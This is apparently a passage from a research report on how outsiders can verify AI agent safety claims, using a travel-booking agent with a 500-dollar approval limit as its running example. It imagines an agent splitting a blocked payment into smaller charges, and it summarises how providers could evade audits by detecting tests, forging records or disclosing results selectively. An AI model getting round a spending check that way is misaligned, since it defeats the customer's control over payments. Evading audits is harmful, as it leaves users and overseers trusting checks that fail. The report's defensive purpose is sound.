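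None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the framework. A second log would help, but their method depends on whoever runs that log being honest. If the travel company ran both logs, it could falsify both. The researchers partly addressed this by obtaining the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched their log exactly. Such copies would not reveal a charge that the hotel tool made without calling the model.

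### Why valid receipts can leave out a payment

Suppose the travel company gives an auditor two receipts for November, one for a 120-dollar train ticket and one for the 640-dollar flight, with the customer's approval. Both signatures are valid. The auditor would have the same two receipts whether these were the only payments or the hotel tool also charged 910 dollars without the customer's approval and produced no receipt.

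Any rule that uses only those receipts must give the same verdict in both cases. It therefore can't correctly conclude that the customer approved every payment above 500 dollars, because that is false in the second case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for any claim about all of an agent's actions when the company or its agent could leave an action out of its own records. Signatures, hash chains and regularly giving an independent party copies of the digests don't help, because the missing payment changes none of them.

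Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. If an independent record shows that the agent made the 910-dollar charge, and a complete record of approvals contains none for that charge, the auditor can reject the claim even if other records are missing.

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing receipt by leaving a gap, but they would not reveal the 910-dollar charge. That charge never reached the program that issues receipts, so the program would number the other two 1 and 2. In the AIR draft, the numbers also start again whenever the program restarts, and a compromised program can choose any number. Tsyrulnikov suggests other measures, such as a list of receipts for each session or a client that rejects replies missing from a public log. These could expose a receipt that the company withheld, but not an action that bypassed the whole system.

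Outsiders can sometimes tell how many receipts there should be. In Bicakci's example, each grant applicant knows they applied and can ask for the matching record. A travel customer knows what they requested, but may not know how many payments the agent made to fulfil it.

### What the payment provider could require

A payment provider can close much of this gap because it can refuse to move the money. It would first check the guardrail's attestation report and register a public key whose matching private key stays inside the TEE. It would then reject any charge from the travel company that lacked the guardrail's signature. The signed message would include the amount, currency, payee and a one-time number, so nobody could reuse the signature for another charge. If the hotel tool bypassed the guardrail and sent a 910-dollar charge directly, the provider would decline it.

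For charges above 500 dollars, the provider would also need proof that the customer approved them. A line in the travel company's chat log would not be enough, because the company writes that log. Zhao gives the example of an agent whose chat interface recorded a confirmation for an email, although the separate server that issues permissions had no matching entry. Zhao argues that the approval must come from an independent record and cover the exact details of the action. The provider could ask the customer directly, showing the airline and the 640-dollar price, but it could not confirm that the customer had read them carefully.

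The provider could then give the customer its own receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a record of what it received, encrypts the record so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The travel company cannot forge these receipts without the provider's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in laptop tests, excluding the time to send it to a log.

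These receipts can also be incomplete. A log operator could return only ten of a customer's twenty receipts, and each of the ten would still pass every check. The provider could prevent this by signing a monthly statement that lists every charge and gives the total number. According to Figuera, no services had adopted Sello by the end of May 2026, and they have little incentive to adopt it. A payment provider may have more reason than most, because it already handles disputes over unauthorised charges.

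The travel company could still open an account with a second provider, or the hotel could charge the customer's card itself. The safety claim should therefore list every account that the agent can use. The customer's bank can more easily find charges that bypass the approved provider because it sees every charge to the card. The bank could issue a separate card number for the agent and decline any charge that didn't come through that provider. Most actions other than payments have no equivalent of the bank, so the company would have to route all outgoing messages for those actions through a gateway that someone else controls.

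## Checking from outside which model and safeguards are answering

A payment provider that refuses unsigned charges can enforce the 500-dollar limit whichever model proposes the payment. But a different model might be more likely to split a purchase into smaller charges, so the booking argument also depends on its sixth premise, that the model answering customers is the one the developer evaluated. Outsiders can partly test this premise by studying the model's answers. Better evidence requires help from the company that runs the model.

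### Why a safety result lapses

A safety test applies to one combination of weights, prompt and settings, and companies have commercial reasons to change any of these. A common change is quantization, which cuts each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that its effect varies between models. On a set of maths problems, the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 scored about 20% and its 8-bit copy 15%, but the larger version scored 36% either way. These results don't measure safety, but they suggest that a tester cannot assume a compressed copy behaves like the original.

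Safety scores can also differ between services that offer a model under the same name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, sent harmful requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's own API and through three resellers that claimed to offer it. Under an attack that disguises requests by reversing characters, the harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Anyone testing through a reseller would have underestimated the real model's risk. With GPT-5-mini and a different attack, one reseller's score was double the official score, though both were very low.

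A company can also change a model's behaviour while it answers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Claude Fable 5's original safeguard around frontier model development. If a classifier detected such work, the system would silently make Fable's answers worse, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Tests on other subjects would have missed the change because they would not have triggered the classifier. Anthropic replaced this version of the safeguard in June 2026 after public criticism. Forethought points out that a company could apply a hidden change to one political party or even one person, and suggests that developers publish standards for the whole system as well as the model.

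### Comparing answers with a known model

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but a provider can easily defeat it. The test became much less accurate when Cai and colleagues used the system prompt to tell three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA. Classifiers trained on samples of text work better for unrelated models, which they told apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier research. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

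Model equality testing compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. It counts how often two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position, then calculates:

difference = average matches within collection A + average matches within collection B − 2 × average matches between A and B

If two answers share 12 tokens on average, whether they come from the same collection or different ones, the difference is zero. If answers from different collections share only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the tester shuffles the answers between the collections many times and recalculates it each time. The service fails the test if at most 5% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original.

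In Cai and colleagues' experiments, this test detected compressed copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when the provider used the compressed copy for only 20% of answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. Honest providers can also fail the test because their software calculates answers slightly differently.

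Some APIs return the probability that the model gave each token, which is a more sensitive signal. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software tests they studied, but a provider can stop returning the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues used similar tests on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three popular ones. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases it matched a different model from the one advertised, and in three more the match was unusually weak. For example, the "GPT-5" sold by two resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each reseller.

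Zhang and colleagues also tried the tools on six services they had set up themselves, three of which secretly used another model.

| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a 3% error rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so errors of this kind are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. Individual results are less certain. For example, one reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, which costs more, so the reseller had little reason to substitute it. The results cover only three unofficial resellers, so they are weak evidence about companies that serve their own models.

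*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a cheaper test for such resellers, tried on 16 models from 10 families. The test also estimates what share of answers comes from a substitute model, which matters if the reseller mixes two models.

All these comparisons need a trusted reference. With an open model, the tester can run a copy. With a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own API, so a comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that has changed the model for everyone. The booking agent's customers are in an even weaker position because they can't give a reference model the same secret system prompt and tools.

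### Sending requests that the guardrail should stop

Suppose an auditor with an ordinary account books the 640-dollar flight, and the payment goes through without approval. That disproves the company's claim but does not explain the failure. The program may never have called the guardrail, or the guardrail may have run and misread the currency. The auditor sees the same charge in both cases and would need the company's logs, or many more test purchases, to tell them apart.

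Guardrails that classify text are harder to probe because they make mistakes even when they work as designed. Llama Guard, for example, missed 46% of unsafe examples in the proof-of-guardrail tests. If the model itself never refuses, an unsafe request is only about twice as likely to get through with no guardrail as with Llama Guard, so one success is weak evidence that the guardrail is missing. Ten successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, since a guardrail with that error rate would miss all ten requests only about once in 2,400 sets of ten. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, and ten versions of the same request might all get through because of the same flaw.

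Skilled testers can also defeat a classifier that is running. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an automated system that attacks the company's classifiers for biological weapons. In all 24 comparisons, it matched or beat the best human entry in Anthropic's bug bounties, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. An outsider who gets past a classifier with an attack like this has therefore not shown that the developer turned the classifier off.

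A blocked request is ambiguous, because the model itself may have refused it. The auditor can learn more by testing close to the limit. If a charge of $499 goes through and a charge of $501 waits for approval, the system probably has a $500 limit. But an instruction in the system prompt could have the same effect, so the auditor might next try to persuade the agent to skip the approval, which may work on a model but won't work on code that only compares two numbers.

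### When the provider recognises a test

A dishonest provider can pass these tests by treating testers differently. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, then sends anything that looks like a test to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by writing new prompts, copying the habits of real customers and using ordinary accounts and payment cards. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their study because a warning might have changed what the resellers served. But an auditor can't be sure a disguise worked. It is safer to wait until the provider has answered before choosing which requests to check. This requires a reliable record of the requests and answers.

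### Rerunning logged requests

If the provider keeps such a record, an auditor can rerun a logged request on a trusted copy of the system and compare the results. This works well for the booking guardrail because version 1.4 should always reach the same decision given the same payment and rules file. A single mismatch therefore means the log is wrong or the server ran something else.

Models are harder to check because identical inputs can give slightly different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. If each result is rounded to four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 0.8 to 1,000 gives 1,001. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of its calculations. A tiny difference can change one token,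 which then affects every later token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with random choice turned off received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

One solution is to fix the order of the calculations. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that does this, so an auditor can rerun a request and compare the digests of the two answers. The auditor must use exactly the same software and driver, and in practice the same type of hardware, which is difficult if a provider uses several kinds of chip.

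Karvonen and colleagues instead check whether a difference is small enough to be a rounding error. To choose each token, a model gives every candidate a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the candidate with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. Suppose the auditor calculates totals of 5.50 for "Lisbon" and 5.46 for "Porto", but the provider's answer contains "Porto". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.04. If the total for "Porto" were 2.10, rounding would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

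The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests, and about 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect, especially when the honest runs came from two types of chip. Checking also takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the auditor can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

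The auditor needs the model's weights for this check. Anyone can download an open model and check its providers this way without special cooperation, as long as random choice is turned off. For a closed model, the developer would have to let the auditor work on its premises or rerun the requests in hardware that both sides trust.

### How many requests to check

Rerunning every request would roughly double the work, so auditors check a sample. Suppose the company mishandles a share p of its requests, and the auditor picks n requests at random. Each pick has a 1 − p chance of having been handled correctly. The chance that all n were handled correctly is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one mishandled request is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

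If the company mishandles 1% of requests, an auditor who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled request (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951).

| Share of requests mishandled | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The total number of requests hardly matters, so 300 checks are as informative for ten million bookings as for a hundred thousand. If 300 checks find no failures, the auditor can be fairly confident that the company mishandles less than about 1% of requests, but ten million bookings could still include tens of thousands of failures. Sampling can therefore find widespread problems with few checks, but it is poor at finding rare ones, such as a hidden change that affects a single customer.

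The formula assumes every check gives the right answer. If checks recognise only 80% of bad requests, the chance of finding at least one in the 1% example falls from 95% to 91%. False alarms may be a bigger problem, because if checks wrongly flag 1% of good requests, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms.

The log must also be complete, since the auditor can only select from the entries it contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence that the operator can't tamper with, showing what a group of AI computers has processed. This could reveal work missing from the company's log, but the proposal doesn't cover computers that the operator never declared.

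Finally, the company must not be able to predict which answers will be audited. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company sends a commitment to its calculations with every answer, and the auditor behaves like any other customer until the answer arrives. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) makes the selection public. After the deadline for logging receipts, everyone receives a new random number, hashes it with each receipt, and converts the result to a fraction between 0 and 1. If the audit rate is 1%, jobs with fractions below 0.01 get an audit. The company can't know the fraction when it answers the request, and can't change the receipt afterwards.

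If a company could calculate from its own records which parts the auditor would check, it could keep forging records until one would pass the check. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found that one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a small model. Even if each sample had a 90% chance of exposing the forgery, the company would need only ten attempts on average, or about an eighth of a second.

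### Mathematical proofs of a model's answer

A provider can also prove that a particular model produced an answer. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, then proves that those weights turn the given prompt into the given answer. The customer can check the proof without the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about them.

These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that W times X equals Y, a verifier can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results. This takes far fewer steps than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong Y will almost certainly give a mismatch. Proof systems extend this idea to a whole model and use commitments so the verifier doesn't have to see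 W.

Until recently, proving which model produced an answer took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. In November, Solberg (2026) reported that Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A customer buying a 640-dollar flight might well accept that price, but might not accept the wait.

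Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only open models. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes up about 135 megabytes. To avoid rounding differences, the provider must serve a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. That version's preferred next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions, so the provider would have to repeat its safety tests on the new version.

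Anthropic has developed a zero-knowledge system called FlashProve. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, and proves about 111 tokens per second on one processor when handling 24 requests at once. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and hides the weights. By default, however, a proof checks only one token of the answer. FlashProve also can't show that the provider made its random choices honestly or didn't cut the answer short. FlashProve is a rival to Solberg's own system, Sable, but Solberg credits it with smaller proofs and a machine-checked protocol, which Sable lacks.

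Providers can save money by proving only part of each calculation. Lim and Yong divided a 70-billion-parameter model's work into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last, and three others chosen at random, which took 21 minutes. If one of the other 161 chunks were false, the sample would have only a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. At that rate, it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it.

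For the booking agent, even a complete proof would cover only the model's proposal to pay, not the payment itself.

### Models too large for secure hardware

Running the model inside a TEE adds much less overhead than proving its answers. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor with and without a TEE. With 64 requests at a time, the TEE reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%.

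The largest models are harder to protect because they don't fit on one processor. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Every processor must then prove what it is running, and the connections between them need protection too. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, says current secure hardware is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. That was in May, and the limits may be easing, since OpenAI began a pilot of attested private processing in November.

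A provider can run the model on ordinary hardware and recheck parts of the work later in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the TEE never has to hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that does this for closed models. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers. While answering a request, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their digests. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and a TEE recalculates only those, without revealing the weights. Because this checks only a sample of the blocks, the customer gets only partial assurance.

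Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes protecting a small loading program instead of the whole serving system. The loader accepts only programs with an approved signature, so an outsider would have to trust whoever approves them.

### Anthropic's promise of provable inference

In April 2026, Anthropic promised to build a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. It was meant to sign a model's outputs, tying them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic worried that sophisticated attackers might break into its systems and modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals.

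Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported on 19 October that the company had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from particular weights. Anthropic had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. It now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks "provable inference" suggests a narrower method than it needs.

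This is useful protection against intruders, and the fault it found suggests that the checks work in practice. But the announcement does not explain how the prototype works or offer customers a way to check a signature. If Anthropic holds the signing keys and does the checking, outsiders must still trust Anthropic about which model answered. FlashProve could give them independent evidence, but the version Solberg describes is for Meta's model, not Claude.

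### Cooperation, trust and expense

| Method | Help needed from the provider | What the verifier must trust | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | None | The reference copy; that the provider did not recognise the test | Often hundreds of requests |
| Probing the guardrail | None for harmless requests | That the provider did not recognise the test | A few purchases for a fixed limit; many requests for a classifier |
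| Rerunning a sample | Complete logs, seeds and access to the weights | Whoever reruns the requests and whoever keeps the log | Less than the original work for each request checked |
| Running the model in a TEE | Suitable hardware and published measurements | The hardware makers and the host | A few per cent for a small model; often impractical for the largest |
| Proving each answer | A whole-number version of the model and a proof for every answer | The mathematics and the proof software | 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, with Sable |

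Comparing answers is worth doing first because it costs little and needs no permission. It can expose a careless reseller, but a provider that wants to cheat can pass in several ways. Rerunning a random sample seems the best value when an auditor can get access to the weights, since the cost stays low however many customers the service has. Proofs make more sense when the two sides can't agree on an auditor or a hardware maker.

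The travel company could let an auditor rerun its guardrail's decisions now, because it controls the code and the logs. If it rents its model through another company's API, it can't offer the same check for the model. But it could save the model's answers to a few hundred booking requests during its safety tests, then send the same requests every week and compare the answers. A clear change would be a reason to repeat the tests, even if the provider said the model hadn't changed.

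## Why a verified program may still fail to do what was claimed

An auditor who reruns the travel company's logged payments can gain confidence that its servers run guardrail 1.4. But the booking argument has a seventh premise, that the guardrail does what the claim says, and knowing which program is running does not establish it. The customer's reasoning has this form:

1. The server is running program B.
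2. Program B enforces policy P.
3. Therefore, the server enforces policy P.

Here B is guardrail 1.4, and P is the rule that no charge above 500 dollars goes out without approval. Digests, attestation reports and public logs are evidence for the first line. Even if that evidence were perfect, the customer would still need a reason to believe the second line. Often the only reason is the company's word, which the customer wanted to avoid relying on.

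### Two proposals from 2004

Computer scientists noticed this gap when remote attestation was new. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) gives the example of someone who checks whether a distant computer is running the email program Outlook 5.1. That person wants to know whether the program follows some security policy, but they can't learn this from a signed hash. Updates also make hashes hard to use. If users can install any combination of ten patches, the program has 1,024 possible versions, each with its own hash.

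Haldar and colleagues proposed running the application inside a trusted virtual machine, a modified version of the software that runs Java programs. The remote party sends the virtual machine a test, and the virtual machine runs it on the application and signs the result. In one prototype, the test monitored a file-sharing program's outgoing messages to check that the program gave its own address and offered only files that existed. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the test.

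This method checks what an application does, so two different applications can both pass. But the distant party still has to identify the virtual machine by its hash and trust it to behave properly. Similarly, the booking agent's customer has to trust the guardrail instead of the whole agent, which is an improvement because the guardrail is much smaller and easier to check.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, published the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble worried that companies would use attestation to refuse service to people who ran Linux or other less common software. They wanted a computer to prove that it had some property, such as strict separation between programs, without revealing its exact configuration. Ideally, the hardware would determine the property itself, but they concluded that this was difficult, if not impossible, so they relied on a trusted third party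 to examine a configuration and sign a certificate that it has the property.

With such a certificate, the second line of the argument for guardrail 1.4 would rest on the signer's authority. But Imamura points out that the signature proves only that the third party signed, not that anyone inspected the program.

### Two programs that return the same photographs

In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, which helps people prove that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw image to Private Cloud Compute, where a program checks the camera's signature and produces the finished JPEG. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, asked whether attestation and public logs can show that an approved program doesn't also learn from the photographs.

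Researchers wrote two small server programs that each resized a photograph and returned it as a JPEG. The second program also used a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photograph for one step of training a small neural network, then stored part of the gradient, the numbers used to adjust the network. A simulated hardware key signed each program's measurement, and both measurements were in a simulated public log.

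The client accepted both programs for all 27 test photographs and received byte-identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected that program, which confirmed that the checks were working.

The program stored about 48 kilobytes of gradient for each small photograph, enough to reconstruct the image almost exactly. In the first layer of this type of network, the gradient for each weight is the pixel's value multiplied by the bias gradient, another number the program stored. If the pixel's value is 0.7 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the weight's gradient is 0.14, and anyone who has the stored numbers can divide 0.14 by 0.2 to recover 0.7. The reconstructed images differed from the originals by at most 0.00000006 per pixel value.

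Husain and Nguyen ran this simulation on their own machines, and they state that their results do not show that Apple trains on these photographs. Exact reconstruction also depended on the network and training step they chose, and would not be possible with many others.

The client could see that the two measurements differed, but it had no rule for preferring one. Outsiders can inspect the server software that Apple publishes, and a careful reader might find extra training code there. The experiment therefore applies to a client that accepts any logged program when nobody has examined what the program does. That conclusion didn't need an experiment, but the working example shows that the hidden behaviour can add little delay, only 3 to 57 milliseconds per photograph, depending on the file's size.

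Husain and Nguyen recommend denying such programs permanent storage and outgoing connections unless the programs need them and an independent auditor has checked how they are used. This makes the reviewer's job easier, because whether a program computes a gradient matters much less if it cannot save or send it.

### A forgotten exemption in the guardrail

The travel company might likewise have two approved builds of its guardrail in the public log. Both hold charges above 500 dollars until the customer approves them, but the second exempts charges from one airline. An engineer added the exemption during a storm so that stranded customers could rebook quickly, and nobody removed it. The customer's app accepts a server running either build.

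If the exemption affects one payment in 50,000, an auditor who tries 300 random payments on both builds has only about a 0.6% chance of seeing a difference. (The hidden gradient was harder still to detect, because no number of returned photographs would have revealed it.)

Anyone who read the source code would probably notice the extra line. Source review is therefore the simplest way to supply the missing premise, and it may be enough for a guardrail only a few pages long. In a longer program, reviewers can easily miss an exemption that depends on several distant pieces of code.

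### Proving a spending limit

A formal proof covers every possible input, including the rare ones. The central rule of the guardrail could be:

allow = (amount ≤ 500) or approved

The company wants to prove that if the guardrail allows a charge above 500 dollars, the customer has approved it. For such a charge, "amount ≤ 500" is false, so "allow" can be true only if "approved" is true. That completes the proof. The build with the forgotten exemption has a different rule:

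allow = (amount ≤ 500) or approved or (airline = X)

The proof now fails, because a 640-dollar charge from airline X goes through without approval. It fails however rarely customers use that airline.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a guardrail can enforce exactly. A guardrail can exactly enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because it needs only a running total and a reliable clock. It can't exactly enforce a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, because the judgement of whether a text contains personal information can be wrong. Ray also proves that a guardrail acting before each payment cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't take the money back if no confirmation arrives. The travel company avoids this problem by requiring approval before payment.

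In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their guardrail allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, no rule forbids it, it meets every requirement and no necessary fact is missing. They proved that the guardrail's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. In simulated customer-service tasks, agents without the guardrail made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, while agents with it made none.

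But people had written those formal rules from policies in ordinary English, and Sankar and colleagues had formalised only the parts that a check on tool calls could enforce. The researchers also asked a language model to judge whether the agents had broken the English policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guardrail and 5.6% with it. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are rough, but some of the 5.6% may have broken parts of the policies that the formal rules left out. The guarantee also depends on the guardrail receiving accurate facts and on every consequential call passing through it.

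A proof could miss the guardrail's currency error for the same reason. If the formal rule doesn't mention currency either, the proof will succeed despite the error. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that existing systems often use a language model to translate English into formal rules, without validating the result.

One way to catch such mistakes is to state an outcome that must never happen and check the rules against it. With *Tether* (2026), a user might specify that secret data must never reach the agent. The tool then tries either to prove that no sequence of actions allowed by the policy leads to that outcome or to find one that does. The policy in its main example has 24 rules and many exceptions, so a short statement about outcomes is much easier to review than the policy itself. Whoever writes that statement must still remember to include details such as currency.

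Proofs also take extra work. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into simpler automatic checks, notes that a rival system with stronger guarantees needs a formal contract for each policy. Proved rules can also be too strict to be useful. In another test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

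### Guardrails that people can only test

A classifier that looks for dangerous or misleading text relies on learned weights rather than a rule like "amount ≤ 500" that a reviewer could check. Nobody can define "dangerous" precisely enough to prove that the classifier always recognises it. A reviewer could prove that the surrounding program blocks everything the classifier flags, but would have to run tests to estimate how often the classifier flags the right text.

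Testing a random sample can show roughly how often the classifier misses similar examples, but attackers look for examples unlike those in the sample. Ray shows that a statistical guarantee from ordinary test data does not automatically hold for requests that an attacker has rewritten to fool the classifier. In some cases, the only way to achieve the promised rate is to block everything.

Ray also points out that blocking an action can change what the agent does next. If a guardrail stops the booking agent's 640-dollar payment, the agent might try two 320-dollar payments. Recordings of the agent working without a guardrail would not include that response, so testers need to run the agent and the guardrail together.

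### Auditing source code that stays secret

Source reviews and proofs usually require access to the code, which the travel company wants to keep confidential. It could show the code to an auditor and ask customers to trust the auditor's signature, as Sadeghi and Stüble proposed. Imamura's attestable audit replaces that signature with one from secure hardware. The company loads its source code into a TEE, where a public program runs a chosen set of checks. The hardware then signs the verdict together with a digest of the code.

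An attested build of the same source connects this verdict to the running server. The digests in the table are invented. The source in the table includes the guardrail and the rest of the virtual machine's software.

| Evidence | Source code | Build settings | Running program | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit certificate | c5d81e3a | 60b2f794 | – | The audit's settings and verdict |
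| Build certificate | c5d81e3a | 60b2f794 | 7d20e6b1 | – |
| Server's attestation report | – | – | 7d20e6b1 | – |

The customer's app obtains the server's report, which shows that program 7d20e6b1 is running. The build certificate shows that this program came from source c5d81e3a with build settings 60b2f794. The audit certificate has the same source and settings digests, so the app can confirm that the audit's verdict applies to the running program without reading the source code.

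If the company audits the clean guardrail but builds the one with the forgotten exemption, the source digests in the audit and build certificates will differ. If it audits and builds the clean version but runs something else, the server's report won't match the build certificate. As with the build tools, the app has to check the audit tool's measurement against a public release, or the company could write an audit tool that passes everything.

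The company can even keep a formal proof secret by giving it to a checker inside the TEE. The public audit settings contain the statement that the checker must verify, so customers could learn, without seeing the code or the proof, that the guardrail never allows an unapproved charge above 500 dollars. This would be strong evidence for the second line of the argument.

Imamura's much more modest prototype checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it with a security tool called Bandit, and produces a signed report. The prototype demonstrates the audit certificate but not the rest of the chain. Bandit looks for common security mistakes, so it isn't designed to flag an exemption for one airline.

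The design does not address the quality of the audit tools. Imamura leaves customers to decide how much to trust each verdict, and verdicts can differ greatly in strength. A clean result from fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, means only that no failure appeared during that run, whereas a proof covers every input. The audit may also miss a library that the server loads from outside the finished program, so the server has to measure that library separately.

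### Benchmark scores tied to a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a similar name to Imamura's, but it measures how a model performs on a benchmark instead of checking source code. The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and scoring code, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware signs the score together with digests of the model and the test, and the result goes into a public log. When customers later use the model in another TEE, that TEE can check the model's digest and link each reply to the score.

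The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The TEE couldn't use a graphics processor, so the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. The table compares the prototype with the same compressed model on an ordinary server and with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

| Measure | TEE | Ordinary server | Graphics processor |
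|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues say their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as using a graphics processor. That seems too low, because their prices give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the ratio for the ordinary server without the TEE.

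Newer hardware has made such audits much faster. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor that both support attestation. Measuring and signing the work added less than 11% to the time for common operations. In a presentation by Asokan, one of the researchers, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, the added time for running a benchmark ranges from 0.12% to 10.11%, depending partly on how the system stores the test data. The added time therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle, at least for models small enough to run on one graphics processor.

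A more serious problem is that a customer may learn little about the product from a genuine score. The three benchmarks cover summarising articles, answering exam questions and responding to toxic messages. A customer could verify that the booking agent's model got 51.4% of the exam questions right and still not know whether it would split a $640 fare into two charges. The tests also used short, general instructions instead of a real agent's system prompt and tools.

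Even the toxicity score is weak evidence of safety. A small classifier labeled which replies were toxic, so the score includes its mistakes. Only 1.78% of the prompts were attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

Developers can also audit a compressed copy and offer customers the full model, with a certificate that the copy was made from it. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's score as a valid approximation of the full model's, but the seven-point gap in exam results is a reason to be careful. Customers would have better evidence if developers served them the audited copy.

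### Publishing only the good results

In both systems, a company can run many audits and publish only the ones it likes. Imamura acknowledges this problem, known as selective disclosure. The travel company might try ten code scanners and show customers the report from the only one that found no problems. The report would be genuine, and its digests would match the running program.

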